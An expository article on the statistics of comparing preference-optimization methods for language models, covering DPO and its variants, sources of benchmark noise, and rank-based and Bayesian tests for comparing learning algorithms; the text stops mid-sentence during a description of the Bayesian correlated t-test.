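# How confidently one alignment method can be declared better than another

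## What is compared when one alignment method is called better

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better. Developers use it late in training to make models more helpful, more pleasant to read and less willing to assist with harm. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many methods for it, most of which differ mainly in the loss, the formula that training minimizes. A paper that introduces a new loss usually reports that it beats older ones. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, reported higher scores than the popular method DPO in all four combinations of starting model and data tested. How much such a result establishes depends on what "better" means and on how much the scores would change if the same people repeated the work.

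### From raw text to preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a model that continues text rather than one that answers questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with stray web text about executive orders and calendar systems. Tülu 3 405B, which other developers made by training that model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

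Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict tokens, but now in written examples of good answers. These examples don't show which answers to avoid. Preference pairs do, because each consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "losing").

The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It begins with a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

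$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same reward, a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards the higher-scoring ones in limited steps. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a frozen copy, the reference model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing answers that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

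All this takes several models and constant generation of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it, now known as DPO. The penalized objective has a known best solution: a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solved for the reward, that relation reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left(\log \frac{m^*(y)}{m_0(y)} + \log Z(x)\right)$$

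where $m^*(y)$ is the probability of the answer under the best model, $m_0(y)$ its probability under the reference model, and $Z(x)$ the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What is left, for each pair, is a loss on the language model itself:

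$$\text{DPO loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{m(y_w)}{m_0(y_w)} - \log \frac{m(y_l)}{m_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $m(y_w)$ is the probability of the whole preferred answer under the model in training. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised that probability relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ converts their difference, scaled by $\beta$, into a predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of this prediction, so it is larger when the prediction is lower. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs in the data set.

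At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The scaled gap is now 1, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The pair also changes the model less than before, because DPO weights each pair by how wrong the prediction is (0.5 at the start, 0.27 now). Because the loss depends only on the gap, it falls even when both answers become less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO.

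Four later losses recur in the comparisons:

- Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, puts a squared error in place of the log-sigmoid, which pulls the gap towards a fixed target instead of widening it without end.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs no pairs, only single answers marked desirable or undesirable.
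- The loss in *ORPO* (2024) drops the reference model and adds to the supervised fine-tuning loss a term that compares the odds of the two answers.
- SimPO also drops the reference model, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.

Alignment methods can differ by only a small edit to the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) writes the scaled gap as $z$, which makes DPO's loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ and IPO's $(z-1)^2$. At $z = 3$, the DPO loss is about 0.05 and still falls as the gap grows, while the IPO loss is 4 and pushes the gap back toward 1.

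### How a trained model becomes a number

Researchers compare losses by training a model with each, giving all the models the same benchmark prompts, and scoring the answers. Where a question has one right answer, as in school mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and checks it against a key. Under this method, called exact-match scoring, a correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong. According to Lambert, a change in how the prompt is formatted can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

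Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a language model acts as judge and compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new answer. AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark behind many of the published claims, has 805 prompts and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Because judges tend to prefer long answers, it also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for length statistically. Papers usually compare two new methods by their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, such as 22% and 18%, rather than by judging their answers against each other.

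### Where chance and choice enter

Six things could have been different in any comparison of alignment methods: the prompts, the decoding of answers, the judge, the training seed, the hyperparameters, and the starting model with its data.

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those its makers could have written. The standard error estimates how much the average score would vary between such samples. For a win rate near 20% on 805 prompts, it is about 1.4 percentage points if each prompt counts simply as a win or a loss.

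Decoding is the step in which a model picks its tokens, usually with some randomness, so the same model gives different answers on a second run. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 ran each benchmark three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broader knowledge test. Researchers also choose the amount of randomness. Meng and colleagues used three different levels across their four settings. For one setting, they chose the level by trying five values with DPO, then used it for every method.

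Which method scores higher can depend on the judge. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions with ratings from 1 to 10, Meng and colleagues used both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to rate the same models. GPT-4 Turbo rated a Llama 3 model higher after DPO training (7.0, up from 6.9), while GPT-4 rated it lower (8.0, down from 8.1). Differences that small are probably noise, as Meng and colleagues suspected of MT-Bench, but a table of results does not show which differences are noise.

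The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Changing the seed produces a different model, sometimes a noticeably better or worse one. Lambert advises teams to train with several seeds and use the best result, which makes sense for anyone who wants a strong model. But a researcher comparing methods wants to know how each one typically performs, which the best of several runs doesn't show.

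Hyperparameters are settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or $\beta$. Meng and colleagues call tuning them crucial and suspect that earlier papers tuned their baselines too little. They tried four learning rates for every method, three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of the margin for SimPO. If they ran every combination, DPO had 12 tries and SimPO had 48, which gave SimPO more chances to get a high score by luck.

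The starting model and the data affect scores the most. In the same experiments, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% when it started from a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on public data, and 40.3% when it started from Meta's instruction-tuned version and used new preference pairs made from that model's answers. This 22-point difference is larger than the gap between any two losses within any one of the four settings. Lambert likewise considers the choice of algorithm "far less important than the initial model and the data". A change of starting model alters the ranking of losses only if it affects some losses more than others, which does happen. ORPO scored above KTO from the Mistral base model (14.7% to 13.1%) but below it from the Llama 3 base model (12.2% to 14.2%).

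### Four meanings of "better"

"A is better than B" can mean any of four things. Which layers matter depends on the meaning, and each meaning requires a different kind of repetition.

| Claim | What a test has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This model trained with A beats this model trained with B | Prompts, decoding, perhaps the judge |
| Recipe A beats recipe B in this setting | Training runs with new seeds, as well |
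| Recipe A beats recipe B over a population of settings | Starting models and data sets, as well |
| A at its best tuning beats B at its best tuning | The search for hyperparameters, with a stated budget for each method |

One trained model can be clearly better than another on a benchmark even when it is unclear which recipe is better. Suppose one run with A scores 22%, one run with B scores 20%, and the benchmark has so many prompts that its standard error is negligible. The A-trained model is then better on that benchmark, which is all a user choosing between the two models needs to know. But suppose also that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so two equally good recipes would score two or more points apart about a third of the time. These two runs therefore can't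 settle which recipe is better, however many prompts are added.

Twenty runs of each recipe might settle which is better in that setting, but they would not show what happens with another starting model, because all the runs come from one setting. Recipe B might also reach 23% with a learning rate that nobody tried.

Papers on new losses tend to measure the first of these but state their conclusions as the third. There may be no method that is best in general. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the best loss in the family they studied depends on the setting.

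### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose recipe A beats recipe B in nine of ten independent settings. A null hypothesis is the explanation that a test tries to discredit, here that each recipe is equally likely to win any setting. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Ten settings can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins under this hypothesis, and one recipe wins nine or ten settings in 22 of them, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value accounts only for variation in the layer that the test treats as random, so one computed over prompts doesn't show whether the result would hold with new seeds.

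Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when a real difference of a given size exists. If A truly wins 70% of settings, a test on ten settings comes out significant only about 15% of the time, because it requires at least nine wins. With fifty settings the figure is about 78%. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore very little evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

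Multiple comparisons are a problem because every test is another chance of a false alarm. Nine methods make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at 0.05 would still yield about two "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while all three are under Holm. Ethayarajh and colleagues used Holm's method to compare two families of losses on models of different sizes and found a significant difference only at 13 billion parameters and above.

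A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Calculating that probability requires a prior, the probability assigned before seeing the data, which the data then update to a posterior. Suppose either the recipes are equal or A wins 70% of settings. Nine wins in ten are about 12 times as likely under the second possibility. Someone who began at even odds should now put 93% on A's advantage. Someone who began at 10%, having watched many new loss functions come and go, should put 58% on it. That leaves a 42% chance that the recipes are equal, even though the same ten settings gave a p-value of 0.02.

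## Rank tests and critical differences, 1998 to 2016

Researchers developed most of the tests for comparing learning methods by working with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories such as junk mail and ordinary mail. Classifiers took little computing to train, so a researcher could easily repeat a comparison thirty times, but it was less obvious how much evidence those repetitions provided.

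### One data set, split many times

The most popular test in the 1990s compared two methods on a single data set. A researcher put a random two thirds of the data into a training set and the rest into a test set, trained both methods, and recorded the difference between their error rates. After about 30 such splits, the researcher ran a t-test, dividing the average difference by its estimated standard error and counting a ratio above roughly 2 as significant.

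*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) applied this "resampled" t-test to simulated pairs of methods with identical true error rates. The test's false alarm rate was well above the 5% target and rose with the number of splits. The t-test assumes that the differences are independent, but every split reuses the same examples. If the data set contains too many examples that suit method A, then A leads in most splits, and with enough splits the lead becomes "significant". Dietterich concluded that nobody should use the test. A t-test on ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, did better but still gave up to twice the intended rate of false alarms.

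For methods that are too expensive to train more than once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test. It uses only the test examples that exactly one of the two classifiers gets wrong. If A alone is wrong on $a$ examples and B alone on $b$, the statistic is

$$\frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 60 errors by A alone and 40 by B alone, it is 3.6, just short. With 30 and 10 it is 9.0, although the gap is still 20 examples, because a 30–10 split is much harder to get by tossing a fair coin. With only one training run per method, though, the test supports a claim about two trained models and says little about the recipes that produced them.

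When each method could be trained ten times, Dietterich preferred a test that splits the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. This test captures some of the variation from the choice of training data. But none of the acceptable tests was powerful. On a letter-recognition task, they detected a true difference of about ten percentage points only around a third of the time.

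Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the repeated splits and corrected the standard error. Suppose there are $J$ splits, each with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples. Let the difference between the methods have variance $\sigma^2$ in any one split, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the differences in two splits. The variance of the average difference is then

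$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

Adding splits shrinks only the second term. Meanwhile the variance that a researcher observes among the splits, $S^2$, is on average $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is too small because correlated results resemble each other. Putting the two together, the correct variance is $S^2$ times $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. The correlation is hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio substituted the value it would have if a method's error on an example did not depend on which other examples were in the training set. That value is $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, and it gives

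$$\text{corrected variance} = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2$$

in place of $S^2/J$. For 30 splits of two thirds to one third, the factor in brackets is $1/30 + 1/2$, or $16/30$. The variance is 16 times the uncorrected one and the standard error four times as large, so a t-statistic of 4, which looks overwhelming, falls to 1. A thousand splits would barely help, because the $n_2/n_1$ term stays.

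Nadeau and Bengio tried the correction on samples of 300 letter-recognition examples, comparing a decision tree with a second classifier that they had weakened until the two were equally accurate. The uncorrected test's false-alarm rate was far above the 10% target, while the corrected test's rate stayed close to it. The substituted correlation is still a guess, and if the true correlation is higher, the test remains too lenient. The machine-learning toolkit Weka includes the corrected test as *PairedCorrectedTTester*.

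### The data set as the unit of observation

People who propose a new learning method usually want to claim that it works better on problems in general. Dietterich called the question of which method works better in general perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in the field, and left it open. Demšar (2006) gave what became the standard answer in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*.

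Demšar first surveyed how researchers compared methods in papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003. Depending on the year, between a quarter and half of the relevant papers used some procedure to compare methods overall. Many ran repeated t-tests on pairs of methods, and only a few papers a year corrected for the number of tests.

The proposed alternative treats each data set as a single observation. Repeated splits within a data set only make its score more reliable, and the sample size is the number of data sets, often fewer than 30. Separate data sets don't share examples, so this approach avoids the overlap that undermined the resampled t-test. Noise in the individual scores reduces the test's power but doesn't invalidate it, provided the noise is independent across data sets. However, no test across data sets can detect an error that recurs on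 every one of them, such as a badly tuned baseline.

Comparing methods by their average scores over data sets is open to two objections. A point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one, and a single data set can dominate the average. A method that gains 20 points on one data set and loses 2 on each of nine others comes out ahead by 0.2 points on average, although most users would be worse off with it. A paired t-test on the differences is open to both objections. When there are few data sets, it also assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which cannot be checked with so few.

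For comparing two methods, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the differences between their scores and ignores the exact sizes. The example in the table is C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. The plain version fixed $m$, the minimum number of training examples in a leaf, at 0 and $cf$, a confidence setting, at 0.25. Three other versions tuned $m$ (C4.5+m), $cf$ (C4.5+cf) or both (C4.5+m+cf). The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table first gives the change in AUC from tuning $m$ alone and ranks those changes by size. The last four columns rank the versions on each data set, with 1 as the best and tied versions given the average of their ranks.

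| Data set | Change from tuning $m$ | Rank of change | Plain version | $m$ tuned | $cf$ tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CMC | +0.033 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
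| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheum | +0.047 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean rank | | | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

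Tuning $m$ improved C4.5 on ten data sets, hurt it on two and made no difference on two. The signed-rank test ranks the 14 differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 14 for the largest, then adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses, splitting the ranks of zero differences equally between the two sums. The sums are 93 for the tuned version and 12 for plain C4.5. If the versions were equally good, each sum would be around 52.5. With 14 data sets, the result is significant at the 5% level when the smaller sum is 21 or less, so 12 is significant (the p-value is about 0.01).

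The sign test is cruder because it only counts wins. Splitting the two ties evenly gives the tuned version 11 wins out of 14, which Demšar lists as significant. The exact binomial p-value is 0.057, though, so Demšar's table of thresholds is a little too lenient here, as it is for five wins out of five (0.0625). The sign test is also weak. When Demšar repeatedly drew ten data sets from a collection of forty and compared the same classifiers on each draw, the signed-rank test nearly always gave lower p-values than the t-test, and the sign test gave much higher p-values than either.

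Some researchers counted only the wins that were statistically significant on an individual data set, because the others might be due to chance. Demšar responded with a thought experiment in which method A beats method B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though chance could not explain all 1,000 wins together.

### Several methods at once

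Comparing four methods means testing six pairs, and testing each at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. Researchers therefore usually start by testing whether the methods differ at all. Only if that result is significant, they run a post-hoc test to look for the pairs that differ.

For the first stage Demšar used the Friedman test, which works on the mean ranks in the bottom row of the table. With $k$ methods, $N$ data sets and mean ranks $R_j$, it is

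$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

The bracket is zero when all methods have the same mean rank and grows as they spread out. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this statistic detects differences less often than it should, and proposed

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}$$

which a researcher compares with the F-distribution with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom. In the example the first statistic is 9.28 and the second 3.69. The threshold is 2.85, so the four versions are not all equally good.

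Which ones differ? The Nemenyi test compares every pair. It calls two methods significantly different if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks when every ordering of the $k$ methods is equally likely. The multiplier $q$ grows with the number of methods to allow for the extra pairwise comparisons. At the 5% level it is the familiar 1.96 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.102 for nine.

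With four methods and 14 data sets, the critical difference is $2.569 \times 0.488 = 1.25$. The best and worst mean ranks are only 1.18 apart, so no pair differs significantly, even though the Friedman test established that some difference exists. This can happen because the post-hoc test has less power. At this level, we can conclude only that some of the methods differ.

Demšar then relaxed the level to 10%, which lowers the critical difference to 1.12, and drew the result as a critical-difference diagram. In text form it looks roughly like this:

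```
mean rank   4                   3                   2                   1
            +-------------------+-------------------+-------------------+
                             ^ C4.5 (3.14)
                                  ^ C4.5+cf (2.89)

^ C4.5+m (2.00)

^ C4.5+m+cf (1.96)
joined                       ======
joined                            ====================
CD = 1.12   ======================
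```

Better methods are further to the right. A bar joins methods whose mean ranks are less than one critical difference apart, so two methods that share no bar differ significantly. Here, plain C4.5 differs significantly from each of the two versions with tuned $m$.

C4.5+cf shares one bar with plain C4.5 and another with the two better versions. According to Demšar, the data are insufficient to place it in either group. It cannot belong to both, since the groups differ from each other. A bar never shows that the methods it joins perform equally well, and with few data sets a bar can easily span the whole diagram.

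### One control, or all pairs

A researcher who only wants to know whether tuning improves on plain C4.5 needs three comparisons instead of six, each between plain C4.5 and one tuned version. Fewer comparisons need less correction, so the Bonferroni-Dunn test uses the same formula for the critical difference with a smaller multiplier, 2.394 instead of 2.569.

Holm's method can detect still more differences. It needs a p-value for each comparison, calculated from the gap in mean rank divided by its standard error, here 0.488. Compared with plain C4.5, the version with both parameters has a p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.017, the version with $m$ alone has 0.019 against 0.025, and the version with $cf$ alone has 0.607 against 0.05. The first two comparisons are therefore significant.

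| Procedure at the 5% level | Comparisons | Significantly better than plain C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi | All six pairs | None |
| Bonferroni-Dunn | Three, with plain C4.5 | C4.5+m+cf |
| Holm | Three, with plain C4.5 | C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m |

The scores are identical in all three rows, so a researcher who picked the procedure after seeing the results could pick the conclusion too. Researchers have to choose the control before they see the data. In a paper that proposes a new method, the natural control is that method, which is compared with each of the older ones.

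A review of existing methods has no natural control, and trying each method as the control in turn would lose the protection against false alarms. For such studies, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, considered the Nemenyi test too conservative and recommended procedures that can detect more differences from the same p-values.

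Holm's method, applied to all pairs, is the simplest of these. Shaffer's procedure also uses the fact that if A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. Once a researcher rejects one of the three equalities among A, B and C, at most one of the other two can be true, so the next p-value only has to be below 0.05, while Holm's method would require 0.025. With five methods there are ten equalities, and after the first rejection at most six can still be true, so the next threshold is 0.05/6, compared with 0.05/9 under Holm's method.

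Bergmann and Hommel's procedure applies this logic fully by listing every set of equalities that could all be true together. It keeps an equality only if, in at least one set containing it, every p-value is above 0.05 divided by the number of equalities in the set. Five methods give 51 such sets and nine give 21,146, so the computation soon becomes heavy.

García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 data sets. Of the ten pairwise differences, four were significant under the Nemenyi test, five under Holm's method, six under Shaffer's, and eight under Bergmann and Hommel's. Those eight differences separated the classifiers into two good ones, two middling ones and one poor one. The more powerful methods need no new experiments, so there is little reason to use the Nemenyi test except that its single critical difference is easy to draw.

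### What few data sets can't show

No choice of procedure makes up for having very few data sets. If two methods are equally good, all $2^N$ patterns of wins and losses across $N$ data sets are equally likely, and in two of them one method wins on every data set. A two-sided test, which counts lopsided results in either direction, therefore can't give a p-value below $2/2^N$. This minimum is 0.125 for four data sets, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six, the signed-rank test can't reach the 5% level even if one method wins every time by a huge margin. Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in four settings, which is too few to reach that level.

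Corrections for multiple comparisons raise the minimum number of data sets needed for significance. Comparing one control with eight other methods under Bonferroni requires at least one p-value below 0.00625, which takes nine data sets. Comparing all 36 pairs among nine methods takes eleven. These minimums assume that one method wins on every data set, and a realistic mixture of wins and losses needs many more.

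The formula for the critical difference relies on a large-sample approximation, so it can hide this limit. For two methods and four data sets, the critical difference is 0.98. A method that wins on all four has a mean rank 1 better than its rival's, so the difference looks significant, although the exact p-value is 0.125. Demšar advised using the approximation behind the Friedman test only with more than ten data sets and more than five methods, and exact tables otherwise.

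The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of data sets, $N$, so adding data sets narrows it slowly. With four methods, 88 data sets are needed for the Nemenyi test to establish a difference of half a rank between two of them.

### The influence of the other methods

The gap between two methods' mean ranks depends on which other methods are in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili argued in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015, final version 2016) that this makes the Nemenyi test and similar tests unsuitable for comparing pairs of methods. The procedures that García and Herrera recommended start from the same mean ranks, so the objection applies to them too.

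Benavoli and colleagues give an example with 20 data sets. Method A scores 50 and method B scores 80 on the first ten, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. Any sensible test of these two alone gives a p-value of 1. They then add three methods that all score between A and B on the first ten data sets. On the other ten, two of the three beat both A and B, and the third loses to both. Although A's and B's scores are unchanged, A now ranks four places below B on the first ten data sets and only one place above it on the rest. The gap in mean rank is 1.5, which exceeds the critical value of about 1.4, so B counts as significantly better than A.

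This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a paper compares a new method, three weaker variants of it and an older method B on 20 data sets. Papers often include such variants to show which components matter. The new method beats B on ten data sets and loses on ten. Where it loses, it ranks one place below B. If all three variants also beat B wherever the new method does, the new method ranks four places above B on those data sets. Its mean rank is then 1.5 better than B's, which exceeds the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.36 for five methods and 20 data sets, so it is declared better than B despite winning on only half the data sets.

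The other methods in the pool can also make the mean-rank test miss a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a case in which B was truly better than A and beat it on roughly 86% of data sets, while three other methods were far better than both. With 20 data sets, a sign test on A and B detected the difference 94% of the time, and the mean-rank test detected it 4.6% of the time. The three strong methods never ranked between A and B, so the gap in rank was the same in both tests. But the standard error in the mean-rank formula assumes that all five methods could finish in any order, which makes it $\sqrt{5}$ times as large. As a result, the mean-rank test detected the difference only when B won on all 20 data sets.

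The third example compares naive Bayes with a refinement of it, hidden naive Bayes, using results from seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. Adding two of the other five classifiers gives ten possible pools of four. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes in seven of these pools but not in the other three.

A mean rank is a poor basis for saying that method A is better than method B, which is the claim readers usually take from it. It is arguably a fair description of how a method stands among a particular set of competitors, and for that purpose the choice of competitors should affect the result.

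Benavoli and colleagues recommended testing each pair of methods separately, using only those two methods' scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs. The signed-rank test is better when the differences in score are roughly symmetric, and the sign test is better when they are not. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the signed-rank p-value is 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are being compared, far below the corrected threshold for six pairs. Benavoli and colleagues thought Bayesian versions of these tests would be better still.

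Even with this remedy, whether two methods differ significantly depends partly on the pool, because the correction depends on how many methods are compared. Under Bonferroni, a p-value of 0.01 is significant among three methods, where the threshold is 0.05/3, but not among four, where it is 0.05/6. Adding a method of no interest can therefore make the difference between two others non-significant.

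Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tried to remove this last dependence in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). Their multi-comparison matrix has a row and a column for each method, ordered by average score. Each cell gives the average difference between two methods, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected signed-rank p-value. Adding or removing a method doesn't change the cells that compare the other methods. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) uses the matrix to compare five classifiers on the 128 data sets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series problems.

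Without a correction, a large matrix will contain some low p-values by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this and advise readers to treat the p-value as a description of how strong a difference is on the benchmark, not as evidence that a similar difference would appear on new data. This falls well short of the original aim of learning which method works better on problems in general, but it may be more honest, because a p-value over data sets supports a conclusion about other data sets only if the ones tested resemble a random sample of them. Researchers generally use whatever collection is available.

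## Bayesian comparison of methods since 2014

The p-value from a rank test doesn't measure how likely it is that one method is better than another, or by how much. Benavoli, Corani and others published a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test in 2014. In *Time for a Change* (2017), Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues called on machine-learning researchers to give up significance tests altogether. Demšar's own 2006 paper had made the rank tests standard.

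Their running example compares five classifiers on 54 data sets from Weka's website. Three belong to the naive Bayes family: naive Bayes itself, hidden naive Bayes, and AODE (averaged one-dependence estimator). The other two are decision trees: J48, Weka's version of C4.5, and a "grafted" J48 with branches added to the finished tree. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation gave 100 differences in accuracy for each pair of classifiers on each data set.

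### The case against significance tests

Benavoli and colleagues quote a published claim that, "at the 90% confidence level", a new method "is able to significantly outperform the other approaches". The 90% is not the probability that the new method is better, though many readers will assume it is.

They also object to the null hypothesis itself. Two different classifiers never have exactly the same accuracy, so the hypothesis that they are equal is false before anyone collects data, and rejecting it adds no knowledge. With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. On a hepatitis data set, for example, the accuracies of naive Bayes and AODE differ by about 0.2 percentage points. The p-value is 0.077 with 15 of the 100 cross-validation results, but 0.048 with all 100, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

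More cross-validation reduces the corrected variance of Nadeau and Bengio only to a point, because one term in it doesn't shrink with extra splits. Adding data sets has no such limit. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, simulated pairs of classifiers with a typical gap of half a point. The signed-rank test gave a significant result more often as the number of data sets grew, reaching about a quarter of the simulations with 50 data sets.

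A p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data behind it. Naive Bayes and AODE differ significantly on the ecoli and iris data sets, with similarly low p-values. But on iris the individual differences run from 0 to 7 points in AODE's favour, while on ecoli they run from 25 points in AODE's favour to 10 points against it.

Finally, a non-significant result does not show whether two classifiers are equivalent. The p-value is 0.62 on a data set about hearing disorders and 0.60 on one about breast cancer. On the first, nearly all the differences are smaller than one point, which suggests that the classifiers are equivalent there. On the second, the differences are much more spread out.

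Significance tests can detect equivalent classifiers, although Corani and colleagues call this impossible. A researcher can test the null hypothesis that the first classifier is at least one point better, then the null hypothesis that the second is. Rejecting both shows that the gap is smaller than one point. The objection does apply to the usual test of exact equality, which machine-learning papers nearly always use.

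### A region of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues replace exact equality with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, they set it at one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. Each comparison then yields three probabilities that add up to 100%: that A is better by more than a point, that the two are practically equivalent, and that B is better by more than a point.

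Researchers have to choose the region's limits, and Corani and colleagues concede that no choice is uniquely correct. They defend a limit of one point because small advantages in experiments tend to disappear in practice, where the data change over time or differ from the training sample in unplanned ways. An analyst who is unsure of the width can report results for several. But a researcher who sets the width after seeing the scores can often choose the conclusion too, so the region is useful only if the researcher declares it in advance.

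Preference optimization has no accepted region of practical equivalence for win rates, and a region of one point either way would be of little use on the common benchmarks. If two models have win rates near 20% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and their results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points. Even if the observed gap were zero, the probability of a true gap under one point would be only about 38% with a flat prior. The region would have to extend almost 4 points either way for the probability of equivalence to reach 95%.

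### One data set: the correlated t-test

The Bayesian correlated t-test starts from the $n$ differences that cross-validation produced on one data set, with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$. It treats each as the true average difference $\mu$ plus noise. Because the training sets overlap, the noise in any two results has a correlation $\rho$, for which the test borrows Nadeau and Bengio's value, the share of the data in each test set. With a flat prior, the posterior for $\mu$ is a Student distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails) with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on $\bar{x}$, with squared scale

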